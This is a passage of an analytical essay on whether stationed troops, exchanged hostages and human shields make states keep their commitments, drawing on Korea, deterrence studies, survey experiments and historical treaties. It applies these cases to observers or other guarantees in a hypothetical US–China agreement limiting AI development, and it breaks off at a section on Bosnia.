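American presidents have repeatedly tried to reduce the force in Korea. Richard Nixon originally planned to withdraw the more exposed of the two divisions, but American and South Korean officials feared that this would be destabilizing, so he withdrew the one in reserve in 1971. He also pulled the other division back from the front. Jimmy Carter wanted to withdraw all the ground combat troops, about 26,000 people. According to Work, the officials who drew up Carter's plan were also its main opponents, and they spread the withdrawal over several years to leave time for second thoughts. Congress delayed the military aid meant to accompany it. Then new intelligence showed that North Korea's army was larger than previously thought, and Carter shelved the plan in 1979.

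In 2004 the Pentagon announced that it would cut 12,500 of its 37,000 troops in South Korea. It was also preparing to move most of the troops north of Seoul, and most of the headquarters garrison in the city, to bases around Pyeongtaek, about 40 miles south of the capital. President George W. Bush stopped the cuts in 2008, which left 28,500 troops there.

The move worried some South Koreans because an invading army could now reach their capital before it met many Americans. Work responds that North Korean missiles threaten the southern bases too, and that concentrating the troops there has made them a "fat target". He adds that most of the troops are in support units, whose main job in a war would be to receive reinforcements. South Korea has taken over most of the conventional defense, while the United States promises those reinforcements and nuclear protection.

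The force has also become less permanent. During Barack Obama's presidency, the army replaced its last ground combat brigade based in Korea with brigades that each stay for nine months. Of the five largest hosts of American troops, only South Korea had lost assigned personnel during Donald Trump's second term as of late November 2026, according to *Under Trump, US troop assignments rise elsewhere but fall in Korea* (Hwang, 2026). General Xavier Brunson, the American commander in Korea, has defended rotating units as a stronger deterrent, according to *US troop rotations amid 'strategic flexibility' push offer Seoul stronger deterrence* (Hwang, 2026).

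The two allies also cut short their annual exercises in August 2026 and scaled back field training on Trump's orders (Lee and Kim 2026, *US, South Korea to cut length, scope of military drills*). Trump complained that the exercises were costly and sent North Korea a "totally inappropriate and hostile" signal (CBS News 2026, *Trump orders scale-back of military exercises with South Korea*). In July the House of Representatives passed a defense bill, by 216 votes to 212, that restricts the use of funds to reduce the American force in Korea (임 2026, *美하원, 국방비 1700조원 승인…주한미군 감축엔 제동*, Segye Ilbo).

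Shorter exercises would hardly matter if the troops were only a tripwire, because an invasion would kill poorly trained soldiers as surely as well-trained ones. They matter if deterrence depends on how well the troops would fight. Commanders who favor rotation make a similar assumption when they argue that units arrive better prepared after intensive training. But because each brigade leaves after nine months, Washington has regular opportunities not to replace it. Work reports that congressional staff worried about this possibility during Trump's first term.

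### Numbers and vulnerability

Poast and Reiter argue that troops deter mainly by changing the local balance of power. A force large enough to defeat an attack, or to slow it until help arrives, makes a fait accompli less attractive. They also examine Belgium in 1914. Germany's war plan required it to cross Belgium quickly and defeat France before Russia was ready. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the plan, thought that the Belgian army could not prevent this but that a British army in Belgium would make it very difficult. Poast and Reiter infer that a substantial British garrison could have deterred Germany, but a token one probably would not have. Schlieffen's writings support this, but Britain sent no garrison before the war, so we can't observe how Germany would have responded to one.

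Even a large force may fail to deter an enemy willing to fight a long war. American troops in South Vietnam, for example, did not deter North Vietnam.

Slack has a more favorable view of small forces. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* examines 36 crises between 1945 and 1986 in which one state tried to protect another from an imminent threat. Eleven involved a tripwire, which Slack defines as a force of at least 300 facing a local imbalance of at least eight to one. In eight of the eleven, the protecting state could bring up enough reinforcements after an attack, and none of those ended in conventional war. Two of the other three did, when India seized Goa from Portugal in 1961 and when Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 despite the Greek troops there.

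If the two wars had fallen at random among the eleven cases, there would have been only about a 5 percent chance of both falling among the three without reinforcements. That supports Slack's claim that a tripwire needs the capacity to escalate behind it. But all eleven cases had tripwires, so comparing them can't show whether a tripwire is better than none. Slack also counts a crisis as a success if the challenger used any method short of conventional war, which makes the Berlin blockade a case of successful deterrence.

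Slack's case studies offer better evidence on the tripwires themselves, because some of the forces came and went. Libya repeatedly waged conventional war in Chad when French troops were absent, and held back when they returned. In the Taiwan Strait in 1958, Chinese forces fired on Nationalist supply ships that sailed alone but stopped attacking those with American escorts. China faced American nuclear weapons throughout the crisis, so they cannot explain why it treated the two groups of ships differently.

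Korea in 1950 is not among the eleven cases. The United States eventually sent enough forces to drive North Korea back, so if the advisers counted as a tripwire, Slack would have a clear case of one failing. He could answer that advisers are not a combat force, or that Stalin did not expect reinforcements to arrive in time. The second answer is close to Poast and Reiter's view. Slack thinks a much stronger defender can reverse a conquest later, but agrees that speed is essential when the two sides are more evenly matched.

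### Presence as a signal

Gartzke and Kagotani studied 45 American allies from 1950 to 2001. For each year, they calculated the share of an ally's rivals that started a militarized dispute with it, which includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They compared this share with how fast American spending on troops in that country was growing relative to overall spending. Faster growth was associated with fewer disputes, but growth in spending on troops stationed nearby was associated with more.

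One view is that troops deter more by showing which allies Washington values most than by forcing it to fight. Soldiers' pay is a useful signal because the government has to spend that money every year and could have spent it elsewhere. Troops kept nearby are more flexible, so a rival can't be sure which ally they would protect.

The estimated benefit of troops in the country is small, however. If spending on them grows by an extra 100 percentage points, roughly equivalent to doubling the force in one year, the odds of a dispute fall by about 9 percent. The same increase for nearby troops roughly triples the odds. When Gartzke and Kagotani compared each ally only with itself over time, the benefit of troops in the country was no longer statistically significant, but the harm from nearby troops still was. They consider that test unnecessary because few countries differed much from the rest.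 But it most resembles the comparison between Korea in 1949 and 1950, and it gives little support to the idea that sending an ally more troops makes it safer.

*Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study, reached a different conclusion about nearby troops. It compared the locations of American tanks, infantry, aircraft and ships since the Second World War with records of disputes and wars, and tried to correct for the tendency of the United States to send troops to places that are already dangerous. Heavy ground forces, such as armored units, had the clearest deterrent effect, especially when they were in the region but not necessarily on the front line. The study found little if any evidence that air and naval forces deterred attacks.

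RAND found that light ground forces inside the threatened country were associated with more disputes, though not with more wars. Of RAND's results, this one bears most directly on tripwires, but it relies heavily on the case of Japan. RAND suggests that light forces may provoke an adversary, or tempt it to test American resolve, without being strong enough to deter it.

The success of heavy forces fits Poast and Reiter's argument about the local balance. But armored units are also expensive and slow to move, so deploying them both adds strength and shows commitment, and the RAND data cannot separate the two effects. The finding on nearby troops is harder to reconcile with Gartzke and Kagotani, perhaps partly because they counted spending on all military personnel together, whereas Frederick and colleagues distinguished armored units from lighter, more mobile forces.

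The RAND researchers also looked at about two dozen crises in which the United States rushed in forces after tension had risen. Just over a quarter of these escalated to major clashes or war, compared with about two-thirds of all crises. None escalated after the United States sent ground troops. But the countries it supported were no more likely than others to get what they wanted from the dispute.

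## Survey experiments on attacks against troops abroad

A tripwire depends on the idea that a government must respond after an enemy kills its people. Ford's mild response to the killings at Panmunjom is a counterexample, but we can't tell from it how much public pressure he had to resist. Survey experiments come closer to measuring that pressure. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same crisis, for instance with and without American deaths, and compare how many people in each group want to use force.

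*Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (Musgrave and Ward, 2021) describes two experiments on Americans. Hypothetical attacks on troops stationed abroad increased support for escalation "only modestly", and respondents seemed to want revenge more than they cared about the country's reputation. Musgrave and Ward concluded that, pending further research, people should be less confident that such troops strongly commit a government. The journal *Foreign Policy Analysis* published their article on the tripwire effect in October 2023. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that discussed the work with them, went further and called tripwires misguided.

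### How much deaths change opinion

*How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea...* (Good Authority 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which Ward and Musgrave tested whether the mere presence of American troops affects support for intervention. They recruited 1,200 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each person five pairs of invasions. The invasions differed at random in 15 ways, including how many American troops were in the victim's country. Respondents were about three percentage points more likely to support intervention if troops were there, whether the force was a few thousand or tens of thousands. An alliance treaty added about five points.

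The chance of success and the expected casualties mattered much more. Support was about 15 points lower when intervention would probably fail than when it would almost certainly succeed. It was about 17 points lower when respondents read of more than 10,000 possible American casualties instead of several hundred. This supports Poast and Reiter's argument about faits accomplis, since an invader's quick victory makes a counterattack look both hopeless and bloody. However, nobody attacked the American troops in these scenarios, so the experiment could not measure anger over their deaths.

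Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, did describe a death, and found a larger effect. In 2016 they asked 1,761 Mechanical Turk respondents about a dispute with China over American military access to the East China Sea. The share willing to use force was 40 percent among those who read only the background, and 64 percent among those who also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. Reading about the attack also made more people willing to accept economic losses, military deaths and some risk of war, but the share who would accept any level of risk rose only from 3 percent to 6 percent.

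The other versions help explain this result, because a death made people more willing to fight only if they could blame China for it. In one version, a Chinese pilot flew dangerously close to an American plane and hit it on the third pass, killing the American. In another, the same maneuvers ended in a near miss. Support for force was 58 percent after the collision and 46 percent after the near miss, although respondents drew similar conclusions about China's intentions and military strength both times. In the last version, the American pilot died in a storm on a routine exercise, and respondents became no more willing to stand firm.

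Another survey varied the number of deaths but kept the attack the same. According to an article posted by Vandenbroeck, the pollster NORC asked 2,000 ordinary Americans and 700 former policymakers to imagine a Chinese attack on an American aircraft carrier. Half read that 250 sailors had died and half that nobody had. Support for a counterstrike was 57 percent among those who read about deaths and 51 percent among those who read that nobody had died. If each group contained about 1,000 people, sampling error alone could put the true difference anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

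| Experiment | Versions compared | Support for using force |
|---|---|---|
| Good Authority | American troops in the invaded country, or none | About 3 points higher with troops |
| Vandenbroeck | Attack on a carrier with 250 deaths, or with none | 57% against 51% |
| Dafoe and colleagues | Collision that kills a pilot, or a near miss | 58% against 46% |
| Dafoe and colleagues | Plane shot down and pilot killed, or no incident | 64% against 40% |

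The 24-point effect of the shootdown combines anger at the attack with anger at the death, because the comparison group read about no incident. In the NORC survey, about half of respondents wanted to strike China even when nobody had died. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so we can't subtract one result from another. But the results suggest that much of the public reaction comes from the attack itself, and that soldiers' deaths add less than Schelling's remark about the Berlin garrison implies.

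The number of deaths seems to matter less than one might expect. One pilot's death in a collision had at least as large an effect as the deaths of 250 sailors. When the French general Ferdinand Foch was asked in 1910 how small a British force would be of practical use to France, he answered that one soldier would do, and that the French would make sure he was killed. This is mildly encouraging for a lab observer program, which would probably involve dozens of people rather than thousands.

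### Disapproval of a leader who backs down

Two older experiments instead measured disapproval of leaders who made a threat and didn't carry it out. Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president who had threatened to push out an invader and then did nothing. Respondents disapproved of the president more if 20 Americans had died in the early fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns told British respondents that terrorists had captured British soldiers and that the prime minister had threatened to act but had not. Respondents disapproved of the prime minister more if four British combat pilots had also died.

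These results concern the audience costs Fearon described, and they don't show that the public wanted a war. Someone may think less of a president for breaking his word and still be relieved that he did. Both scenarios also begin with a threat, whereas a tripwire is supposed to bind a leader who would rather not have made one. A leader who expects to lose votes by doing nothing may also expect to lose more by starting a war that goes badly.

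We also can't infer what other governments expect from what voters want. 38 North's *Public Perceptions About What the US Would Do if North Korea Invaded South Korea* (2025) reports that nearly a quarter of Americans surveyed believed the United States would do nothing in that event, despite the thousands of American troops in the country. South Koreans were more confident that it would at least send weapons and intelligence. If many Americans doubt that their own tripwire would work, a foreign leader could too.

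Allies are another audience. *Rethinking Reassurance* (Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg, 2018) argued that Washington could reassure its allies better with advanced unmanned weapons and offshore forces than by permanently basing thousands of American soldiers in Poland. An enemy can destroy a drone without killing anyone, so the proposal gives up the vulnerability on which a tripwire depends and relies on the weapons' capabilities.

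### Revenge and reputation

The experiments produced conflicting evidence on why deaths increase support for force. Musgrave and Ward's results suggested that the motive was revenge, but in the NORC survey only 36 percent of the public called revenge a very important factor. Among those who favored a counterstrike after the sailors' deaths, 53 percent said force was necessary to protect America's reputation, compared with 16 percent of those who opposed one.

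The two results may differ because the studies asked different questions. NORC asked people for their reasons, which may mostly explain why about half of them would have hit back anyway. Musgrave and Ward studied what changes when an enemy attacks troops. Dafoe and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Their respondents cared most about avoiding a conflict that could kill many people, and more about America's reputation than about punishing China. But when the pilot died at Chinese hands, punishing China and honoring the pilot gained the most importance as reasons, while the effect on concern for reputation was weaker.

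If this is right, a government's reputation is at stake whenever a rival breaks an important agreement, and deaths mainly add a desire for revenge. Expelling observers unharmed would not create that desire, and the sending state would have a reputation to defend even if it had never sent observers.

### Deaths that did not bring a wider war

In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers, the *Kearny* and the *Reuben James*. The 126 deaths caused little public outrage, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent, which suggests that the danger deterred more young men than the desire for revenge attracted. Five weeks after the second attack, Japan bombed Pearl Harbor and American opinion swung in favor of war.

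A truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen in their barracks in October 1983, and President Ronald Reagan pulled the Marines out within months. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia. President Bill Clinton sent reinforcements but announced at the same time that American troops would leave by the end of March 1994. The public did not punish either president for withdrawing.

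Beirut and Mogadishu are imperfect tests of a tripwire, because the United States had less at stake there than in West Berlin and its alliances did not depend on holding either place. The attacks on the destroyers are harder for defenders of tripwires to explain. Roosevelt wanted to help Britain defeat Germany, but even the deaths of Americans did not lead to a declaration of war.

Dafoe and colleagues list incidents that ended differently. In 2006 Israel went to war in Lebanon after an attack that killed three of its soldiers. American military operations surged after four contractors were killed in Fallujah, Iraq, in 2004. In 2014 the Islamic State's beheading of two American journalists reversed public opposition to military action in Iraq. The contractors and journalists were civilians, so killing civilians can evidently provoke a country too.

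In all three incidents, however, the retaliating state was far stronger than the group it attacked and already in conflict with it. Neither would be true of China and the United States in a dispute over AI. Both lists also consist of memorable examples chosen to make a point, so we can't use them to estimate how often deaths lead to war.

### How leaders stir up or calm anger

Leaders have considerable influence over whether an incident leads to war. The political scientist Rachel Stein found that a leader can use the right rhetoric to turn a vengeful public's anger into support for war, but that such publics do not seize on every provocation and force a reluctant leader to fight. Other surveys have found that a president can greatly reduce disapproval of a decision to back down by explaining it.

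A leader who wants to fight can use even a doubtful incident to win support. President Lyndon Johnson's administration won support for a larger role in Vietnam partly by citing a second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that never happened. The Chinese government has both encouraged and restrained public anger. It allowed large anti-American protests in 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after a collision with an American surveillance plane killed a Chinese fighter pilot.

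The offender can also influence the reaction. Dafoe and colleagues infer from their historical cases that incidents provoke people more when they are fatal, public, intentional and disrespectful, and less when the offender apologizes and pays compensation. A host state that wanted to remove observers could control most of these features. It could cite a security review, thank the observers for their work, buy their plane tickets and let the sending state decide whether to publicize their removal.

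### Expulsion instead of death

There is little evidence on how the public reacts when compatriots are expelled or detained, and none of the experiments above tested an expulsion. Davies and Johns's scenario, which included captured soldiers, comes closest to a detention, but terrorists held the soldiers, and the experiment varied the deaths of other servicemen, not the capture.

Real cases suggest that governments usually respond to expulsions in kind. When Western countries expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats in 2018 over the poisoning of a former spy in England, Russia expelled a similar number of Western diplomats. In a one-way observer program, the sending state would have none of the host's inspectors to expel in return.

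Detention causes more anger, but it also gives the detainees' government a reason for caution. After the 2001 collision, China held the American plane's 24 crew members for 11 days, and Washington got them back with a carefully worded letter of regret. In December 2018, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, soon after Canada arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei. Canadian opinion of China worsened sharply, but Canada spent much of the next three years trying to get the men home. Detained observers might weaken the response to a breach, as human shields would.

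In the earlier example of a host deciding whether to defect, the chance of a response was 30 percent with no observers, and deterrence required more than 50. A generous assumption is that each point of public support for force adds a point to the chance of a response. An effect as large as that of the 250 dead sailors would then raise the chance to 36 percent, and the host would still defect. The effect of the shootdown, 24 points, would raise it to 54 percent and deter the host, but the 24 points include anger at the attack itself. An expulsion would probably cause less anger than any of these deaths.

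Export controls and other economic penalties need less public anger behind them than a war does, so a government might impose them even if voters barely noticed the expulsion. It would do so mainly because officials would suspect that a lab that suddenly sent its observers home had something to hide. Respondents in the shootdown experiment drew a similar inference when they judged China's intentions to be more aggressive after the attack. The expulsion could therefore make a response more likely by improving detection, even if nobody wanted revenge.

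Nearly all of this evidence comes from the American and British publics, but the sending state might be China. Dafoe and colleagues ran a pilot study in China with results similar to their American ones, so Chinese citizens probably react to provocation too. But China's leaders do not face competitive elections, and they have more control over what the public learns and whether it can protest. An American government trying to predict Beijing's response to an expulsion would therefore learn more from how China's leaders viewed the breach than from how angry their citizens were.

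## Hostages given to secure treaties and contracts

A hostage can back a promise even if breaking the promise outrages nobody, provided that the holder carries out the threat to harm the hostage. Rulers in medieval Europe used hostages to guarantee treaties, wartime promises and debts. They usually gave hostages to each other instead of seizing them, and in principle the holder could kill a hostage if the giver broke the agreement. In *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, Kosto (2012) finds that people often broke such agreements but holders rarely executed hostages.

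### Brétigny, Madrid and Aix-la-Chapelle

The English captured King John II of France at the Battle of Poitiers in 1356. Under the Treaty of Brétigny, ratified in October 1360, France ceded much of its southwest and promised a ransom of three million gold écus. Edward III of England let John go home to raise the money and took dozens of hostages in his place. They included two of John's sons, other princes and nobles, and citizens of Paris and other large towns.

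France soon fell behind on the payments. One of the sons, Louis of Anjou, tried to negotiate his own release. The English had moved him to Calais, where they let him make short trips if he promised to return. In 1363 he left to see his wife and didn't come back. His father felt dishonored by the escape and the missed payments, so he went back to London in January 1364, perhaps also hoping to renegotiate, and died there in April.

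The hostages did not make France pay on time. John returned largely because of his own sense of honor, and a less scrupulous king might not have done so. The hostages also had interests of their own. Guy of Blois, a young nobleman, bought his freedom in 1367 by surrendering the county of Soissons. Edward gave it to another hostage, Enguerrand de Coucy, who had meanwhile married Edward's daughter. Engineers who spent years in a foreign lab might also form ties there, and their own government would then have reason to doubt their loyalty.

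In 1525 the army of Emperor Charles V captured King Francis I of France at the Battle of Pavia. In the Treaty of Madrid of January 1526, Francis promised to hand over Burgundy, to abandon his claims in Italy, and to return to prison if he failed to keep these promises. Charles released him that March in exchange for his two eldest sons, who were eight and six. The treaty let France send twelve leading nobles in place of the younger boy. Francis's mother, who was governing in his absence, chose to send both boys and keep the men who could command an army.

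Before signing, Francis had secretly declared that a promise extracted in prison would not bind him. Once he was free he refused to give up Burgundy, and in May he joined an alliance against Charles. Francis's sons spent more than four years in Spain, in increasingly harsh conditions. Under the Treaty of Cambrai of 1529, France got them back and kept Burgundy, but gave up its Italian claims and agreed to pay two million gold écus. Francis evidently thought a province was worth his sons' captivity. He could also be fairly confident that Charles would not kill them, since Charles could ransom them if he kept them alive.

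The third treaty ended the War of the Austrian Succession in 1748. Colonists from New England had captured the French fortress of Louisbourg, on Cape Breton Island, and Britain agreed to return it. Under Article IX of the Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle, reproduced in America's Best History's *1748 Detail*, Britain also promised to send France "Two Persons of Rank" as hostages, because France had promised to restore its conquests in the Low Countries within six weeks and nobody could complete a handover in America that quickly. The hostages would stay until a reliable report arrived that France had its possessions back. Without them, Britain might have been tempted to keep Louisbourg once the French had left the Low Countries.

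Britain sent the Earl of Sussex and Lord Cathcart as hostages. The French took possession of Louisbourg in July 1749, and the two peers went home. The handover angered Massachusetts, where the war may have killed 8 percent of the men, according to America's Best History. But Britain had other good reasons to comply, including the return of Madras, which the French had taken in 1746.

Britain's promise about Louisbourg was unusually easy to guarantee because Britain had to do only one thing, within months, and everyone would know whether it had. France in 1360 had to keep paying for years, and Francis had to give up something he badly wanted. A promise to limit AI development would also last for years, during which the temptation to break it might grow, and the other side might not notice a breach until much later.

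### Whether the holder would carry out the threat

A holder is in the most awkward position after the other side has broken its promise, because harming the hostage will not undo the breach and destroys whatever bargaining value the hostage still has. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives an example from the English civil war of the twelfth century. King Stephen was besieging a castle held by a baron named John Marshal, who offered to surrender in three days if no help came, and gave his young son William as a guarantee. John used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill William, who later became regent of England.

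Friedman thinks Stephen overestimated how much the boy was worth to his father. He adds that John might not have cheated if Stephen had been the sort of man who would kill a child to keep his word. A holder's ruthlessness doesn't help if the giver doesn't care about the hostage, and a more precious hostage may not help much if the giver expects mercy.

Friedman also retells a Norse myth in which the threat was credible but failed. The gods wanted to test a magical fetter on the wolf Fenrir, who agreed to wear it only while the god Tyr kept a hand in his mouth. The gods cared more about keeping Fenrir bound than about Tyr's hand, so they left him tied up, and Fenrir bit off the hand.

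Some holders were harsher than Stephen. The historian Weikert notes that medieval hostages sometimes starved, suffered mutilation or disappeared, and that some holders killed them. A giver therefore had to guess how a particular ruler would behave. The deterrent was the hostage's value to the giver multiplied by the chance of losing the hostage, which is H in the earlier condition for defection.

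### Williamson's two princesses

The economist Oliver Williamson brought hostages into the study of business contracts. His *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes commitments that support an exchange from threats that a rival makes to gain an advantage. He expanded the argument in his book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

In his model, a manufacturer has to buy special equipment to fill one customer's order. Suppose the equipment costs $12,000 and is useless for anything else, and making the goods then costs another $30,000. When the customer places the order, it doesn't know what the goods will be worth to it, and any value from zero to $100,000 is equally likely. The customer learns the value before production starts and can still cancel.

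If canceling is free, the manufacturer has to charge $60,000 to break even. The customer cancels 60 percent of the time, and in the other 40 percent the manufacturer makes $30,000 over its production costs, which on average just pays for the equipment. This is wasteful because nobody makes goods worth $50,000 that would cost only $30,000 to produce.

If the customer puts up a $12,000 deposit, which the manufacturer keeps after a cancellation, the price falls to $42,000. The customer then takes the goods whenever they are worth more than $30,000, even if they are worth less than the price, because canceling would cost it the deposit. Its expected profit rises from $8,000 to $12,500, while the manufacturer breaks even as before. The customer gains by making its own cancellation expensive, because the manufacturer no longer has to charge it for the risk of cancellation.

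| What the customer puts up | Price | Chance of cancellation | Customer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60,000 | 60% | $8,000 |
| $12,000 in cash | $42,000 | 30% | $12,500 |
| Something worth $12,000 to the customer and nothing to the manufacturer | About $49,000 | About 37% | About $7,800 |

In the last row, the customer is slightly worse off than if it had offered no hostage, because it still sometimes cancels for honest reasons and then loses a hostage that is worthless to the manufacturer. Williamson concludes that the ideal hostage for this kind of contract is worth as much to the holder as to the giver, because it then compensates the holder for its losses.

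But a holder that values the hostage may look for an excuse to keep it. Williamson calls this contrived cancellation. The manufacturer could withhold information or do the bare minimum until the customer gives up, or it could invoke a technicality. It could also falsely claim to have bought equipment. Williamson imagines a king who loves his two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage. He advises the king to send the ugly one, because her captor would have less reason to keep her. Losing her would hurt the king just as much, so she is equally good evidence that he means what he says.

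Williamson gives this advice for cases where the hostage serves only to screen out untrustworthy partners. Someone who plans to cheat won't want to hand over a daughter, so the offer is evidence of trustworthiness. If an honest partner might be tempted to cheat later, the holder also wants compensation, and a hostage it doesn't value provides none. Even in ordinary trade, Friedman prefers hostages that are useless to the holder. He points out that a seller holding a rice buyer's cash deposit can keep the money and sell the rice to someone else, but would gain nothing by keeping the buyer's eldest son.

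The sociologist Werner Raub separates these functions in *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), a survey of the theory. In the simplest game he describes, a hostage prevents cheating if it is worth more to the giver than the gain from cheating. That game also implies that a trustworthy person would happily post a hostage of any size, since he never expects to lose it. Raub finds this implausible. Contracts that require an employee to repay the cost of his training if he quits early, for example, usually cover only part of the cost. One reason for caution is that the employee may have to quit for an innocent reason, such as illness. A state that signed an AI agreement would have to worry about false alarms, and the less reliable the monitoring, the less it would want to put at risk.

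These problems can rule out a hostage altogether. Suppose a state would gain 100 by breaking a treaty and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other side would carry out its threat against the hostage. The hostage must be worth more than 200 to the state for the expected loss to exceed the gain. If the holder values the hostage at 40 percent of its worth to the state, any hostage that large is worth more than 80 to the holder. A holder that values the treaty at only 60 would then do better to invent a violation and keep the hostage. If the holder instead valued the hostage at a tenth of its worth to the state, it would gain only 21 by seizing a hostage worth 210 to the state, and would prefer to keep the treaty.

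This leaves out that seizing a hostage on a pretext would damage the holder's reputation, and fear of that damage would make the holder somewhat more trustworthy. It also leaves out that a state might want a useful hostage as compensation if its rival secretly pulled ahead in AI. But the more useful the hostage, the more tempted the state would be to seize it while the rival was still complying.

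### Whole populations as hostages

Schelling viewed undefended populations as hostages even when they stayed at home. He concluded that a nuclear missile that could destroy cities but not the enemy's missiles was in a sense defensive, because its owner had no reason to fire it first. By the same reasoning, protecting a population could be more threatening than leaving it exposed, since a government that no longer feared retaliation might be more willing to attack.

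The United States and the Soviet Union partly accepted this logic in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited defenses against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. Its citizens were still exposed to Russia's arsenal, because no defense could have stopped a full attack.

Cities have the quality that Williamson's king wanted in a hostage. Their own government values them enormously, and a rival would gain nothing by destroying them, so it wouldn't invent a treaty violation as an excuse. But a state that destroyed a rival's city would probably lose its own, so the threat is plausible as a response to nuclear attack but hardly to anything smaller. No American government would expect China to bomb Chicago because a company in California had trained a forbidden AI model.

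### Why states stopped exchanging people

Kosto places the decline of the practice in the early modern period, and historians often cite the two peers of 1748 as one of its last prominent examples. One likely reason for the decline is that killing hostages had become harder to justify. By the seventeenth century, influential legal writers argued that killing hostages for someone else's breach was against conscience, even if the law of nations allowed it. Once rulers expected hostages to come home safely whatever happened, giving hostages did little to deter a breach, because the hostages risked little more than a long stay abroad.

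John II could feel personally bound by his son's conduct because the treaty was largely his own debt. In later states, ministers, parliaments and armies helped decide whether to keep a treaty, and fewer of these people were related to the hostage. Governments also found other guarantees, such as occupying a border town until the loser had paid. After the war of 1870–71, German troops occupied part of France and left when it had paid off its indemnity.

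Armies or armed groups seized most of the hostages of the twentieth century. German forces in the Second World War shot thousands of civilians in reprisal for attacks on their troops. Even so, an American tribunal at Nuremberg held in 1948 that an occupying army might lawfully execute hostages as a last resort under strict conditions. The Fourth Geneva Convention ruled this out the following year by forbidding hostage-taking in wartime.

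A 1979 United Nations convention, which both the United States and China have joined, extended the ban to peacetime. It defines hostage-taking as seizing or detaining a person and threatening to kill, injure or keep holding that person in order to make a third party, such as a state, do something. An engineer who volunteers to work in a foreign lab is not a hostage under this definition, but he would become one if the host refused to let him leave until his government changed its behavior. A treaty therefore couldn't openly allow the host to detain him for that purpose, though the host could still detain him on a spying charge and deny that it wanted anything in return.

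### What a leading AI state could put at risk

A hostage would bind the United States only if Washington valued it more than the gain from breaking the agreement, even after allowing for the chance that China would never carry out the threat. China would also have to gain little from keeping the hostage. These requirements rule out most of the obvious candidates.

A few dozen American inspectors in Chinese labs would probably not be valuable enough as hostages to secure a treaty. Any government would work hard to bring them home, but Francis I left his heir in captivity for four years to keep Burgundy, and a decisive lead in AI could be worth much more. The best American researchers would be more valuable hostages, but their hosts might detain them for what they knew, and their absence would slow the work at home. Francis's mother had a similar reason for keeping her commanders. The researchers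 also work for private companies, so Washington could not simply order them to Beijing.

The children of presidents or technology executives would be more like the medieval princes given as hostages. But a modern president has no right to pledge an adult daughter, and many of the people deciding whether to break the agreement would not be her relatives.

Money avoids these difficulties. The United States could deposit any sum with a neutral country, and China could claim it without hurting anybody, which makes China's threat to claim it easier to believe. Forfeited money could go to a third party instead, so that China would not be tempted to invent a breach. Somebody would still have to decide whether a breach had occurred, and the United States would have to trust that judge with the deposit.

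Russia's foreign reserves show how such a deposit could fail. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's assets. Moscow had placed the money abroad for its own convenience, not as a guarantee. Its opponents could reach the money, but that did not prevent the invasion. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterward that nobody predicting Western sanctions could have foreseen the freeze. If he was telling the truth, the reserves could hardly have deterred his government, because it did not expect to lose them.

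The weights of an advanced AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would make a particularly bad hostage. They are valuable enough, but China could copy and use them, and if it gave them back, it could not prove that it had kept no copy. Chips that a rival could disable but not use would make much better hostages.

China would also have to be willing to inflict the loss. It would hardly dare to kill American engineers, but it could credibly threaten to detain them. Detention would be a much smaller loss, and a government prepared to break an agreement for a lead in AI might accept it.

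## Foreigners at military and nuclear targets in Iraq, Bosnia and Iran

Human shields protect the party that holds or hosts them, unlike medieval hostages, who backed a promise. Iraq used foreign civilians as shields in 1990, and Bosnian Serb forces used UN peacekeepers in 1995. The Russian engineers at Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant went there voluntarily, but they may also have made Israel and the United States more careful.

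### Foreign civilians in Iraq

After invading Kuwait on August 2, 1990, Iraq stopped thousands of Western and Japanese residents from leaving either country. Saddam Hussein called them guests. His government moved hundreds of them to dams, refineries, weapons factories and other places that the American-led coalition might bomb. It began releasing women and children at the end of August and released the French in October, apparently hoping to divide the coalition. On December 6 he said he would free everyone still held. The administration of President George H. W. Bush welcomed the decision but offered nothing in exchange, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Thursday, December 6, 1990*.

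The coalition began bombing Iraq on January 17, 1991. It had spent the fall assembling its forces, and the UN had given Iraq until January 15 to leave Kuwait, so the bombing probably would not have started before then even if Iraq had let every foreigner go in August.

Bush's remarks suggest that the civilians had mattered a little. He said in Caracas that month that their departure meant "one less worry" if force became necessary, according to a transcript from the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library. In the same answer, he called it fruitless to take hostages in the hope of changing the coalition's policy. He had good reason to say so whether or not he believed it, because admitting that the tactic worked would have encouraged Iraq to keep using it.

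Saddam may have decided he was safer without the captives. Vice President Dan Quayle said the release was meant to encourage Congress to take away Bush's option of using force, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that officials feared a climate of peace would undermine the American threat to use force. If Quayle was right, holding civilians had made the American public more willing to fight. That would fit Dafoe and colleagues' view that deliberate, public incidents provoke people most.

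Iraq tried again during the war by announcing that it would hold captured airmen at strategic sites. The coalition kept bombing, and its aircraft hit an intelligence building in Baghdad that held prisoners of war. By then the coalition had accepted that some of its people would die, and the risk to a few more did not change its plans.

### Peacekeepers in Bosnia

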